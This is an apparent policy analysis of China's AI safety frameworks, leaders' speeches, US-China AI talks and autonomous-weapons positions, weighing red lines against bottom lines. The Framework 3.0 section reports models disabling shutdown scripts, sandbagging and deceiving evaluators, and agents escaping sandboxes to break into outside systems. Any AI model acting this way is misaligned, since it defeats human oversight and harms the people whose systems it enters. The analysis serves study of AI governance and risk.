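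A table at the end of Framework 1.0 matches every risk with countermeasures. The only technical measure listed for AI becoming uncontrollable is that systems in key sectors "should be equipped with high-efficient emergency management and control measures". The key sectors are government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety or health. The measure probably wouldn't cover an experimental model that copied itself out of a company's laboratory, although a laboratory seems a likely place for such an event to begin.

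The clause on human control has a similar gap. Framework 1.0 asks users in the key sectors to keep AI "under human authorization" and subject to human control. The Initiative addressed only research and development bodies, so this extends the principle to users such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic system. But the ten recommendations to developers do not repeat the principle. They cover matters such as data security, bias, testing and the ability to return to an earlier version.

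TC260 also wants developers to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold", and says such systems should have safety protection throughout their life cycle. The Framework gives no figure for the threshold. Even with a figure, this would not be a hard limit, because a company whose system crossed the threshold would have to register and protect it but could still build it.

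### Human control, risk grades and off switches in Framework 2.0

Framework 2.0 added a fifth governance principle, which The Straits Times translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also includes a new addendum on trustworthy AI, which begins with human control. According to Sheehan and Singer, the addendum calls for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority".

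Jiang (2025) writes in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the addendum "mandates" ultimate human control. The verb is too strong for a non-binding text that uses "should". The addendum is still more useful than the Initiative's clause because it specifies that people should have the final say on decisions and places the control system at particular stages. An engineer could design for that, for example by letting a bank's AI agent prepare a large transfer but requiring an employee to release the money. Under the Framework, the bank would decide which stages are critical.

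Framework 2.0 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when some measurement passes a limit, while one-click control lets a person stop it at once. Both require deciding in advance what counts as extreme, or at least who may stop the system.

The other large addition is a method for grading risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. SESEC lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The same language model could therefore receive different grades in different settings. It would presumably rank low if a shop used it to recommend books, and much higher if a grid operator used it to balance a province's electricity supply. The grade of a very capable model confined to one laboratory would depend on how the regulator weighs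 its high intelligence against its small scale of use.

Under principle 1.2 of Framework 3.0, regulators grade a risk and then match countermeasures to it (匹配应对措施), so even the top grade leads to stricter measures and not automatically to a ban. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits the practices in its highest risk category. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 grading system rather general and "a bit bureaucratic", and noted that its drafters want each industry's regulators to adapt it. A health or transport regulator could decide to forbid everything in the top grade, but that red line would come from the regulator and not from TC260.

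Framework 2.0 also has a longer passage on weapons, under the heading "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". Here, "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge escapes supervision and reaches terrorists, even though the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks. A count of references to loss of control in 2.0 would mix this problem with that of losing control of an AI system.

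The new passage explains more fully than version 1.0 did how extremists could use AI to learn to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Developers train models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and some models also look up outside documents before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgment that modern models inevitably absorb such dual-use knowledge in training.

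One countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote is nearly identical to the 2024 clause on excluding sensitive training data. It does not address the danger described in the new passage, because a model trained without any weapons data could still retrieve a paper on nerve agents from the internet. Similarly, Framework 2.0 warns that freely available open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its countermeasure is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. In both cases, TC260 improved its description of the danger much more than its countermeasure.

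Sheehan and Singer caution that Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, which they do not expect to change. They consider the attention to weapons and loss of control new and think it may lead to standards, but they judge that China still gives more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice.

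### The commentaries by Wang Yingchun and Hong Yanqing

The best-known use of "bottom line" in connection with Framework 2.0 comes from a commentary on the CAC's website by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He wrote that the Framework aims to hold a bottom line covering national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Jiang, who reported this, also quoted him as calling the new edition a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because its core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control.

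The sentence is Wang's description of the Framework's purpose, and TC260 did not issue it. It is easy to misquote as the Framework's own because it appeared on the regulator's official site, in an explanation of an official document, and uses a phrase the Party often uses. Jiang's article is also unclear about the scope of the bottom line. It describes the bottom line in one place as the aim of the whole Framework, and in another as the higher-level aim of a new section on "derivative" risks, the wider effects of AI on employment, science and society.

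Wang's gloss has some support in the text of 2.0, which refers to risks to human survival and development, as Lin's summary shows. The other two items he chose, national security and social stability, are more revealing, because they are long-standing Party concerns that he groups with human extinction under one term. A bottom line this broad could cover both a politically sensitive chatbot answer and an AI-designed pathogen, and officials would need very different measures for each.

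A year later, principle 1.1 of Framework 3.0 listed national security, the public interest and human survival in its sentence about the safety bottom line. The wording is close to Wang's, but with "public interest" in place of "social stability". TC260 may have followed him, or both may have drawn on ideas already common among the CAC's advisers. The 2026 Framework is the official text to cite for a bottom line that includes human survival. Wang's commentary is evidence of how one well-placed researcher read the previous edition.

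Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, wrote another explanation of 2.0. According to Jiang, Hong said that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival and keep AI firmly under human control. Sheehan and Singer quote him as saying that the Framework had brought existential risks "into policy considerations", and his examples were AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour. The Straits Times describes an expert interpretation on the CAC's website that gives the new principle almost the same purpose and mentions a scenario of "AI breaking loose".

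Hong's claim is more modest than Wang's and easier to check. A risk comes under policy consideration when officials write it down and ask specialists for countermeasures, and officials did both in the Frameworks. Sheehan and Singer treat such explanations as useful evidence of how influential scholars understand the text, but an imperfect guide to how regulators will apply it.

### Self-improvement, deception and shutdown in Framework 3.0

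The preface to Framework 3.0 contains the strongest general warning in the series. TC260 writes that models are beginning to optimise and improve themselves in a way that speeds up their own progress, and that people need to watch whether the pace and direction of the technology will exceed what they can foresee and control. Such self-improvement is usually called recursive, because each improved system helps to build the next. TC260 presents the acceleration as already visible (已显现) but leaves open whether the technology will escape human control.

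The response is that the question needs "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕). The official English version, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), reads "demands attention and vigilance", which is slightly stronger than the Chinese 需要 ("needs"). MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned about superhuman AI, includes the sentence in a collection of statements meant to show that China is willing to cooperate. The sentence is good evidence that the regulator's specialists take the problem seriously, but weak evidence of a limit, because a laboratory could automate all of its AI research and still be vigilant.

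The section on model risks is more concrete. A clause on behaviour that "deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期) warns that a model may break rules to complete a task. It may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, actively deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the clause gives cases from industry reports:

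- Some models received an order to shut down and kept working, after they had altered or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test and performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- In pursuit of higher test scores, models used flaws in their environment to escape isolation and break into real outside systems.

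The box names no company. The escapes resemble an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to The Straits Times, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also escaped the British AI Security Institute's sandbox in August.

These cases are a problem for the off switches in Framework 2.0, because a model that can edit its own shutdown script can interfere with one-click control. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges AI's "interruptibility" (可中断性) and the validity of safety tests. Unreliable tests also affect grading, because a model that hides its abilities may receive a lower grade than those abilities warrant.

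Framework 3.0 also warns that users may remove or weaken an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot update or repair every copy in circulation. The Initiative promoted open source and permanent human control without mentioning any conflict between them, but TC260 now lists that conflict as a risk. The framework criticises closed models too, because their makers design the safety mechanisms alone and outsiders find them hard to audit.

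The clause on autonomous cyberattacks shows why a prohibition would be difficult to write. An agent pursuing a legitimate task may overstep the rules, form the intention to attack a computer system and carry out the attack by itself. A red line against malicious use would not cover this case, since the user wanted nothing unlawful. The rule would have to apply to the developer or operator who gave the agent network access without adequate isolation and monitoring. TC260 says the danger arises when isolation, constraints and real-time monitoring are weak, but its catalogue of risks does not forbid running an agent under those conditions.

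The principles and these warnings contain no prohibitions. TC260 describes what models do or might do, calls the behaviour a risk, and leaves the response to later chapters on countermeasures and guidelines. The Framework is guidance, so even a "must not" in it would be advice until a regulator or a mandatory standard adopted it.

Framework 3.0 leaves room for firmer limits later. The introduction to its principles calls for active research into "consensus norms" (共识性准则) for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, a clause absent from the 2024 text. A red line agreed among governments would be one such norm. However, the clause calls only for research, and the same paragraph makes innovation and development the first priority (第一要务).

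The drafters' general method also works against fixed limits. TC260 wants a mechanism that "runs alongside" the technology (随行伴跑) and improves continually. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen argues that regulators should match the level of safety measures to the specific risks that appear, rather than look for a fixed balance between safety and innovation. This is reasonable for faulty chatbots, since an early rule could be obsolete within a year. It is less reassuring for a model that escapes and copies itself, because it may be too late to adjust the measures once the risk has appeared.

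### Self-replication in the three editions

Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers without permission, is a useful test because it is a simple act to describe. Scientists at IDAIS have made it a red line. TC260 has warned about it since 2024 but has not made it a red line.

Framework 1.0 lists self-replication as one step in a possible sequence that ends with AI trying to take control from people. Framework 2.0 keeps the sequence and adds a cause. In the translation that Jiang quotes, AI might undergo sudden, "beyond-expectation" "leaps" in intelligence before it acquires resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and seeks power. The addition makes the scenario more alarming and also harder to regulate, because tests run a month earlier may give a developer no warning of such a leap.

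Framework 3.0 lists unauthorised acquisition of outside resources among the risks of current models, whereas the first two editions treated it as a future possibility. It appears in the clause on behaviour that deviates from expectations, and neither that clause nor its box names self-replication. Escape from human control in general remains among the derivative risks, where 2.0 had placed the whole scenario. The table therefore uses the clause on unauthorised resources for 3.0, since a model would need computing power and access to other machines before it could copy itself onto them.

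| Question | Framework 1.0: self-replication | Framework 2.0: self-replication after a leap in intelligence | Framework 3.0: taking resources without authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What conduct? | Possible acts by a future AI; no act by a person or company | The same, with a sudden leap as the cause | Acts by current models; no act by a person or company |
| Is the ban absolute? | There is no ban | There is no ban | There is no ban |
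| Whom does it bind? | Nobody; the matching measure addresses systems in key sectors | Nobody; the off switches are a recommendation | Nobody; a general principle divides responsibility among developers, providers and users |
| Who checks? | No one named for this risk | No one named for this risk | No one named in the clause |
| What follows a breach? | Emergency controls, in key sectors only | Possibly a halt to the system, in "extreme situations" | "Timely measures" under principle 1.1, if the harm is serious enough |

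In all three columns, the actor is the AI system. A warning can be written that way, but a rule has to specify what a person or an organisation must do. TC260 could turn the 2024 sentence into a red line by recommending, for instance, that developers not deploy any model that has copied itself during testing. Developers would then know what to test for and how to act on the result. This would change the first three answers in the table, though the recommendation would still have no legal force.

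There are now somewhat better answers about how compliance is checked, but they come from outside these clauses. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, but that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

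It is unclear how well such checks would detect a self-copying model. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, says in the same report that compliance testing is still incomplete. He adds that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. A model that hides its abilities from evaluators would be harder to test for than any of these.

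## Leaders' speeches and positions put to other governments

Xi Jinping used the phrase 筑牢安全底线, "build the safety bottom line solidly", in his keynote at the Shanghai AI conference on 17 July 2026, two months before TC260 published Framework 3.0. The chair's statement of the same day repeats the phrase. The official English version of the speech translates it as "strengthen the line of security", so someone reading only the English would not know that Xi had mentioned a bottom line for AI.

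Until then, senior officials speaking to foreign audiences had mostly talked about brakes, stop buttons and human control. The clearest limits China has accepted or proposed concern weapons, and their key terms are "human control" and "unacceptable".

### Stop buttons and brakes, 2023 to 2025

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke to the Security Council about AI on 18 July 2023. He accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing technological hegemony. In the English text that MIRI quotes, he warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". He asked governments to "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur", and to test AI systems throughout their life cycle so that people can "press the stop button at critical moments".

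The demand about killing comes close to a red line because it specifies one thing that must never happen. The demand for a stop button is that people keep the ability to shut AI down. A developer could claim to meet it by showing that a shutdown command exists, but Framework 3.0 has since recorded models that altered or disabled their own shutdown scripts.

Premier Li Qiang seems to have used the stronger term, "red line", at Davos in January 2024. Press reports quote him, through an interpreter, as saying that AI development needs a red line that nobody may cross. Apart from the principle that people must control machines, he did not explain what would cross it. The reports give the interpreter's English, so he may have said either *hongxian* (red line) or *dixian* (bottom line).

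A year later, on 21 January 2025, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the same forum that unchecked competition between countries over AI was a "gray rhino" (灰犀牛), the term Xi had used in 2019 for neglected dangers. Ding is one of China's top seven leaders and heads the Party's science and technology commission. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, notes that Ding was the first leader at his level to apply the term to international AI competition. Ding also promised that China would not engage in "reckless" competition. Such statements about China's own conduct are rare, though China would presumably decide what counts as reckless.

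Ding compared safety to the brakes on a car, which a driver needs to trust before accelerating on a highway. The comparison suits a government that wants both speed and safety, but it describes a red line poorly, because a driver decides when and how hard to brake, while a red line is the same for everyone.

At home, Xi addressed AI safety at two study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership body, in early 2025. According to Concordia AI, the session on 28 February, on "constructing a safer China", classed AI risks under public security, along with disaster prevention, industrial accidents, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. This grouping suggests that *anquan* here meant protecting the public from large hazards, much as it did in the plenum decision of July 2024.

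The session on 25 April was devoted to AI itself. In the official summary, Xi asked for faster work on laws, policies and ethical principles, and for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应), to make AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Neither "bottom line" nor "red line" appears in that passage. Outsiders see only summaries of these sessions, so he may have used one of the terms when he spoke.

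Li Qiang opened the Shanghai conference that July, when China also released the Action Plan. He wanted countries to form a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible", but did not specify what it should contain.

### The "line of security" in Xi's 2026 keynote

Xi's bottom line comes in the second of the four observations in his keynote, on keeping AI "secure and controllable" (安全可控). A bilingual text from the Yunnan provincial foreign affairs office sets the two versions side by side. In Chinese, Xi calls for legal, monitoring, warning and emergency systems, and then continues:

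> 筑牢安全底线，防范滥用恶用，确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下

In Chinese, Xi Jinping's 2026 opening ceremony speech calls for building a solid safety bottom line, guarding against abuse and malicious use, and ensuring that AI always remains under human control. The printed People's Daily of 18 July has the same characters, so "bottom line" is not an error in one online copy. The official English in *Full text* (Xi, 2026) and the foreign ministry's English summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), both have "strengthen the line of security" instead.

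Someone translating the English back into Chinese would probably choose *fangxian* (line of defence). That word would fit the verb 筑牢, which is usually used with defences, and the list of protective systems just before it. The translator arguably conveyed the sense of the sentence but not the noun, while the translator of the chair's statement kept the noun.

Xi's choice of *dixian* (bottom line) over *fangxian* (line of defence) gave safety a slightly firmer status than the English suggests, because a line of defence can be stronger or weaker, while a bottom line is a minimum that must hold. His choice of *dixian* over *hongxian* (red line) matters more, because he committed China to maintaining a minimum level of safety without naming any act that a company or government must not commit. The only conduct he asked countries to "oppose" (反对) was stretching the concept of national security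 in AI and putting one country's security above another's, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls.

The translation also changes the balance between development and safety. Later in the speech, Xi says that China "always gives equal weight to development and safety" (始终坚持发展和安全并重). The official English replaces this with "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The English version therefore has a vaguer bottom line than the Chinese but gives safety a higher general priority.

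Much of the safety passage repeats the April 2025 session, including the monitoring, warning and emergency systems and the formula "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Besides the bottom line, the most interesting addition is Xi's statement near the end that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve "measures to guard against loss of control" (防范失控的措施).

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised loss of control at a Politburo session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general. She doubts that he necessarily meant the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, leaned toward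 a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. In that sense, a society that let AI make most of its decisions could have lost control even if every system worked as designed.

Arcesati sees a possible clue to Xi's meaning in his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), because inherent risks would include flaws in a model's design. But TC260 uses the same pair of terms and classes AI's escape from human control as a secondary risk, so the distinction is limited evidence of what Xi meant. Still, Xi listed abuse and malicious use separately from human control, so he was evidently concerned about more than people doing harm with AI that remains under their control.

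### Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the nearest thing to an AI red line that China has accepted with another government. The first official dialogue on AI between China and the United States, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, had gone badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls.

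CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the state broadcaster, repeats the Chinese wording: the two leaders confirmed that they should maintain "the decision to use nuclear weapons being controlled by humans" (维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定) and added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese and English versions match closely here.

The clause is narrower than some summaries of it. MIRI describes Xi as agreeing that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons, but the text reserves only one decision for people and does not cover the rest of the system. Software could classify radar data as an incoming missile attack, rank the possible responses and give a president six minutes to pick one. Neither government would have broken its word, because a person would still decide, although that person may have little basis for rejecting the software's assessment.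 Yao's team at Fudan raised the same worry about human supervisors who only give formal approval.

Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports Sun Chenghao's view that a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, so China and the United States need to agree on "red lines" within those systems. Sun, of Tsinghua University, would also include Britain, France and Russia in the agreement. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University likewise lists AI-related red lines in nuclear command among the topics suitable for talks. Both are scholars, and their proposals are not Chinese policy.

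The clause also required little of China, since the verb "maintain" implies that both countries were already doing what they promised. A former American official told ChinaTalk, in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, that Beijing was at first unreceptive to discussing AI risk but changed its approach once it saw that the world expected leadership from the two strongest powers and that there was little downside. Brookings, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, adds that the declaration "did not amount to a formal agreement". Such a promise can still be useful if it gives either side grounds to object when the other starts to automate the decision.

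### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" autonomous weapons

China's most detailed limit is in a working paper that it submitted in July 2022 to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The paper divides such weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems and proposes that states prohibit the first and regulate the second. An unacceptable system has five basic characteristics:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
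- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expect.

An acceptable system may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control. People can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war on distinguishing civilians from fighters, keeping force proportionate and taking precautions.

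This has the structure of a red line, with a prohibited class and criteria for membership. But the paper introduces the criteria as features that unacceptable systems should include, which reads as though a weapon must have all five to be prohibited. Few armies would want such a weapon, because they could neither recall it nor choose its victims. The general principles of the laws of war also already rule out indiscriminate attacks.

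Under China's 2022 working paper, a drone that selects and destroys a vehicle by itself would not meet the third criterion for an unacceptable weapon if an operator could call it back, or the fourth if it attacked only military vehicles. China could therefore build such a drone and describe it as acceptable. Yet a year after the paper, Zhang Jun asked the Security Council to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", which most listeners would take to include this drone. Either he was promising more than the paper did, or he was using "autonomous" in the paper's narrow sense of having no human control at any stage. The second seems likelier, since the delegation had defined the word carefully in 2022 and would have had no reason to give up the definition.

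A narrow ban has some merit because states that reject a broad prohibition might accept one on weapons that nobody needs. They could also widen it later, since the list is open to additions. But a delegation that wanted to restrain current military research would have started with weapons that armies are trying to build.

The State Council Information Office's white paper on arms control of 27 November 2025 keeps to the "acceptable" side of the division. As summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it calls on states to keep weapon systems under human control, make military applications "safe, reliable and controllable", and set up quality control and procedures for responding to risks. It also reaffirms that China will avoid an AI arms race. The white paper warns that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals are "increasingly prominent", and Concordia AI believes this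 was the first time the central government had directly issued a policy document highlighting that danger. The sections on nuclear, biological and cyber weapons do not mention AI. Chemicals were perhaps singled out because China had just co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety and wanted to draw attention to it. Here too, the white paper identifies a hazard without prohibiting anything or specifying who must do what about it.

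### The Bletchley Declaration beside the weapons positions

China, represented by a vice minister, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. Signatories agreed that developers and users should make AI safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, and that countries need to cooperate because many of the risks are international. The signature is good evidence that China accepts frontier AI safety as a subject for diplomacy, but not that it has set a red line, since the Declaration doesn't prohibit anything.

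China sent a more senior representative to the Paris summit in February 2025 than to earlier summits. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi's special representative, and China signed the final statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. Concordia AI judged, however, that the Paris meeting produced fewer concrete safety measures than the earlier summits.

| Question | Nuclear understanding (2024) | "Unacceptable" autonomous weapons (2022) | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |
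|---|---|---|---|
| What conduct? | Handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine | Weapons with the five characteristics | None; it sets general aims for safe AI |
| Is the ban absolute? | No exceptions for that decision; AI may still warn and advise | Yes for that class, but the class is very narrow | There is no ban |
| Whom does it bind? | China and the United States, politically but not legally | Nobody until states adopt it in a treaty | Signatory governments, politically |
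| Who checks? | No one named | No one named | No one named |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The nuclear clause would be the hardest to verify, because an inspector would have to see how a rival's command system works, and no nuclear power is likely to allow that. Verifying the weapons criteria would depend heavily on software that an army can change overnight.

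### The 2026 talks with the United States

The official dialogue lapsed for more than a year after Lima, then revived when President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Four days after he left, a foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to talks between their governments, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement did not say what the talks would cover.

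The American side said more about its aims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", and Trump mentioned possibly working together on guardrails. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) observes that this framing moved the subject away from limits on the two states' own actions. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had used the same metaphor as Ding, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

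The Fudan article, by three research assistants, describes the meeting as developing "a shared strategic understanding on bottom lines" and the leaders as "calibrating bottom lines". The foreign ministry's announcement contains no such language, which comes from commentators, as it did with the Action Plan.

The first talks took place in September, at the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States. Global Times, in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), quotes the commerce ministry as placing them "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The two governments therefore discussed AI safety in the same forum as tariffs, which may make it easier for China to raise export controls. The result could be what Carnegie calls "chips for safety", a bargain in which Washington would ease its chip controls in return for safety commitments.

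Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The two governments agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "Super Intelligence", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A reader who saw only the American text might think China had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people, when it had agreed to discuss AI in general.

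Neither text contains a red line or a bottom line. Both include promises to exchange views on risks and benefits and to communicate about incidents, but neither defines an incident. A case described in CCTV's programme on the talks shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data broke into an Australian government health portal. The company noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, the September agreement would not have settled whether Washington had to notify Beijing, or whether the time taken to do so should be counted from the break-in in June or its discovery in August.

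Bessent tried to clarify some of this before the next summit. On 11 November he said the United States hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to compare standards for testing large models, Phoenix Television reported. Six days later, EconoTimes found in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society and a former Australian prime minister, had told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running.

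Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". That would be close in meaning to a bottom line, but the source is a news aggregator, and one of the governments would need to support the phrase before it could be treated as agreed text. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) emphasises an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries.

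On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri was still proposing topics for the dialogue in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin. He suggested that China and the United States discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That subject would be more concrete than risks and benefits, and could lead to a rule specific enough that a company could violate it.

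Neither government has so far proposed a red line in its public statements on the dialogue. Washington has asked for notification and testing practices, and Beijing has repeated the principle of human control. The red-line and bottom-line language has come from Chinese scholars and state media. For example, China Economic Net wrote on 1 October in *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) that the dialogue would help both countries hold the "fundamental bottom line" (根本底线) of technology serving human development, which is so general that no plausible AI policy would violate it.

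### Signals to foreigners and orders to officials

One view is that these speeches are mainly for show. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, in the DigiChina forum, points out that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to demonstrate that they share international concerns, especially in markets where they want customers. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, takes a harder line, arguing that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith unless Washington keeps up maximum pressure through export controls.

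Officials' actions after the 2025 speeches give this view some support. In March 2025, six weeks after Ding's remarks about brakes, the premier's annual work report to the legislature left out AI safety, and the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. That November, seven months after Xi told the Politburo to build warning and emergency systems, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. It considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

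The opposing view is that officials take their priorities from leaders' words, even when those words sound empty. Concordia AI notes that top officials have rarely called a specific risk a "gray rhino", and that when they did so in finance, government action tended to accompany it, but a handful of cases from another field can't establish a rule. The revised national emergency plan of February 2025 is better evidence. It lists AI among the risks that officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies, and Concordia AI traces this to the Party plenum of July 2024. TC260 later took only two months to put Xi's phrase about the bottom line into Framework 3.0. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the keynote to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

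The translations also suggest, though not strongly, that Xi's "bottom line" was aimed first at Chinese officials, who know how to act when a leader tells them to build something solidly. If the term had been meant chiefly for foreigners, his translators would have had good reason to keep it, since "bottom line" is easy English and sounds firm. Instead, they replaced it with a vaguer phrase, as translators had done with other Party formulas.

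A speech can reassure foreign governments and set work for ministries at once, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. On balance, the evidence favours the second view for monitoring, standards and emergency planning, but it doesn't show that the speeches have set limits on what companies may build. A vice-minister of justice has called for legal red lines on AI, but Xi's instruction to build a safety bottom line is easier to satisfy. An official could carry it out by drafting a standard, funding a warning system or running an emergency drill, and the speech doesn't specify which models to stop.

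## Red lines in domestic law and standards

Chinese law sets limits on AI, and a company that crosses them can lose the right to offer its service. The main rules do not use the terms "red line" (红线) or "bottom line" (底线), which come mostly from officials and commentators describing the law. The limits mainly concern what an AI service may show or offer to the public. None bars a laboratory from building a model with a particular dangerous ability.

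### Li Mingzheng's "red lines and high lines"

Vice-Minister of Justice Li Mingzheng made the clearest official promise of legal red lines for AI on 9 November 2025, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He said that China would "precisely set legal red lines and high lines", according to *Officials call for legal 'red lines' to guide AI growth* (Jiang, 2025). In the reported remarks, Li gave no example of either line and did not explain how they differ.

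Party usage suggests an explanation. When the Party revised its internal rules in 2015, officials described its moral code as a "high line" (*gaoxian*, 高线) for members to aim at, and its disciplinary regulations as the bottom line. On this reading, a legal red line for AI would ban an act, such as cloning someone's voice without consent. A high line would describe good practice that the law does not require, such as voluntarily letting outsiders test a model.

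Chinese speakers usually pair *gaoxian* with *dixian* (bottom line), so Li may have said "bottom line" and the translator may have changed it, as happened with Xi's speech on Hong Kong. Li could also have meant "high-voltage line" (高压线), a common Chinese warning about things nobody may touch. The two phrases would then barely contrast, but a translator would probably have kept the word "voltage".

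Other speakers at the forum were more specific about what officials wanted the law to cover. Yang Jianwen, a deputy director of the CAC, listed gaps in data security, algorithmic bias and deepfakes, and called for stronger enforcement. Beijing's chief prosecutor, Zhu Yapin, said his offices were focusing on crimes such as illegally deleting AI training data and stealing data from cloud servers, in which AI companies are the victims.

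### The content ban in the Interim Measures

The main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023. Article 4 prohibits using these services to generate content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the national image, or promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred. It also prohibits generating violent or pornographic content and false and harmful information.

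This is a red line in form, because "must not generate" (不得生成) prohibits an act without exception. Its scope is much less clear, since the regulator decides what harms the national image.

The measures do not use the terms "red line" or "bottom line". *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025) nevertheless describes them as "placing red lines around algorithmic manipulation, deep synthesis, and unsafe training practices". The term fits only loosely, because deep synthesis, the technique behind deepfakes, is legal in China if the provider labels the result and respects other people's rights.

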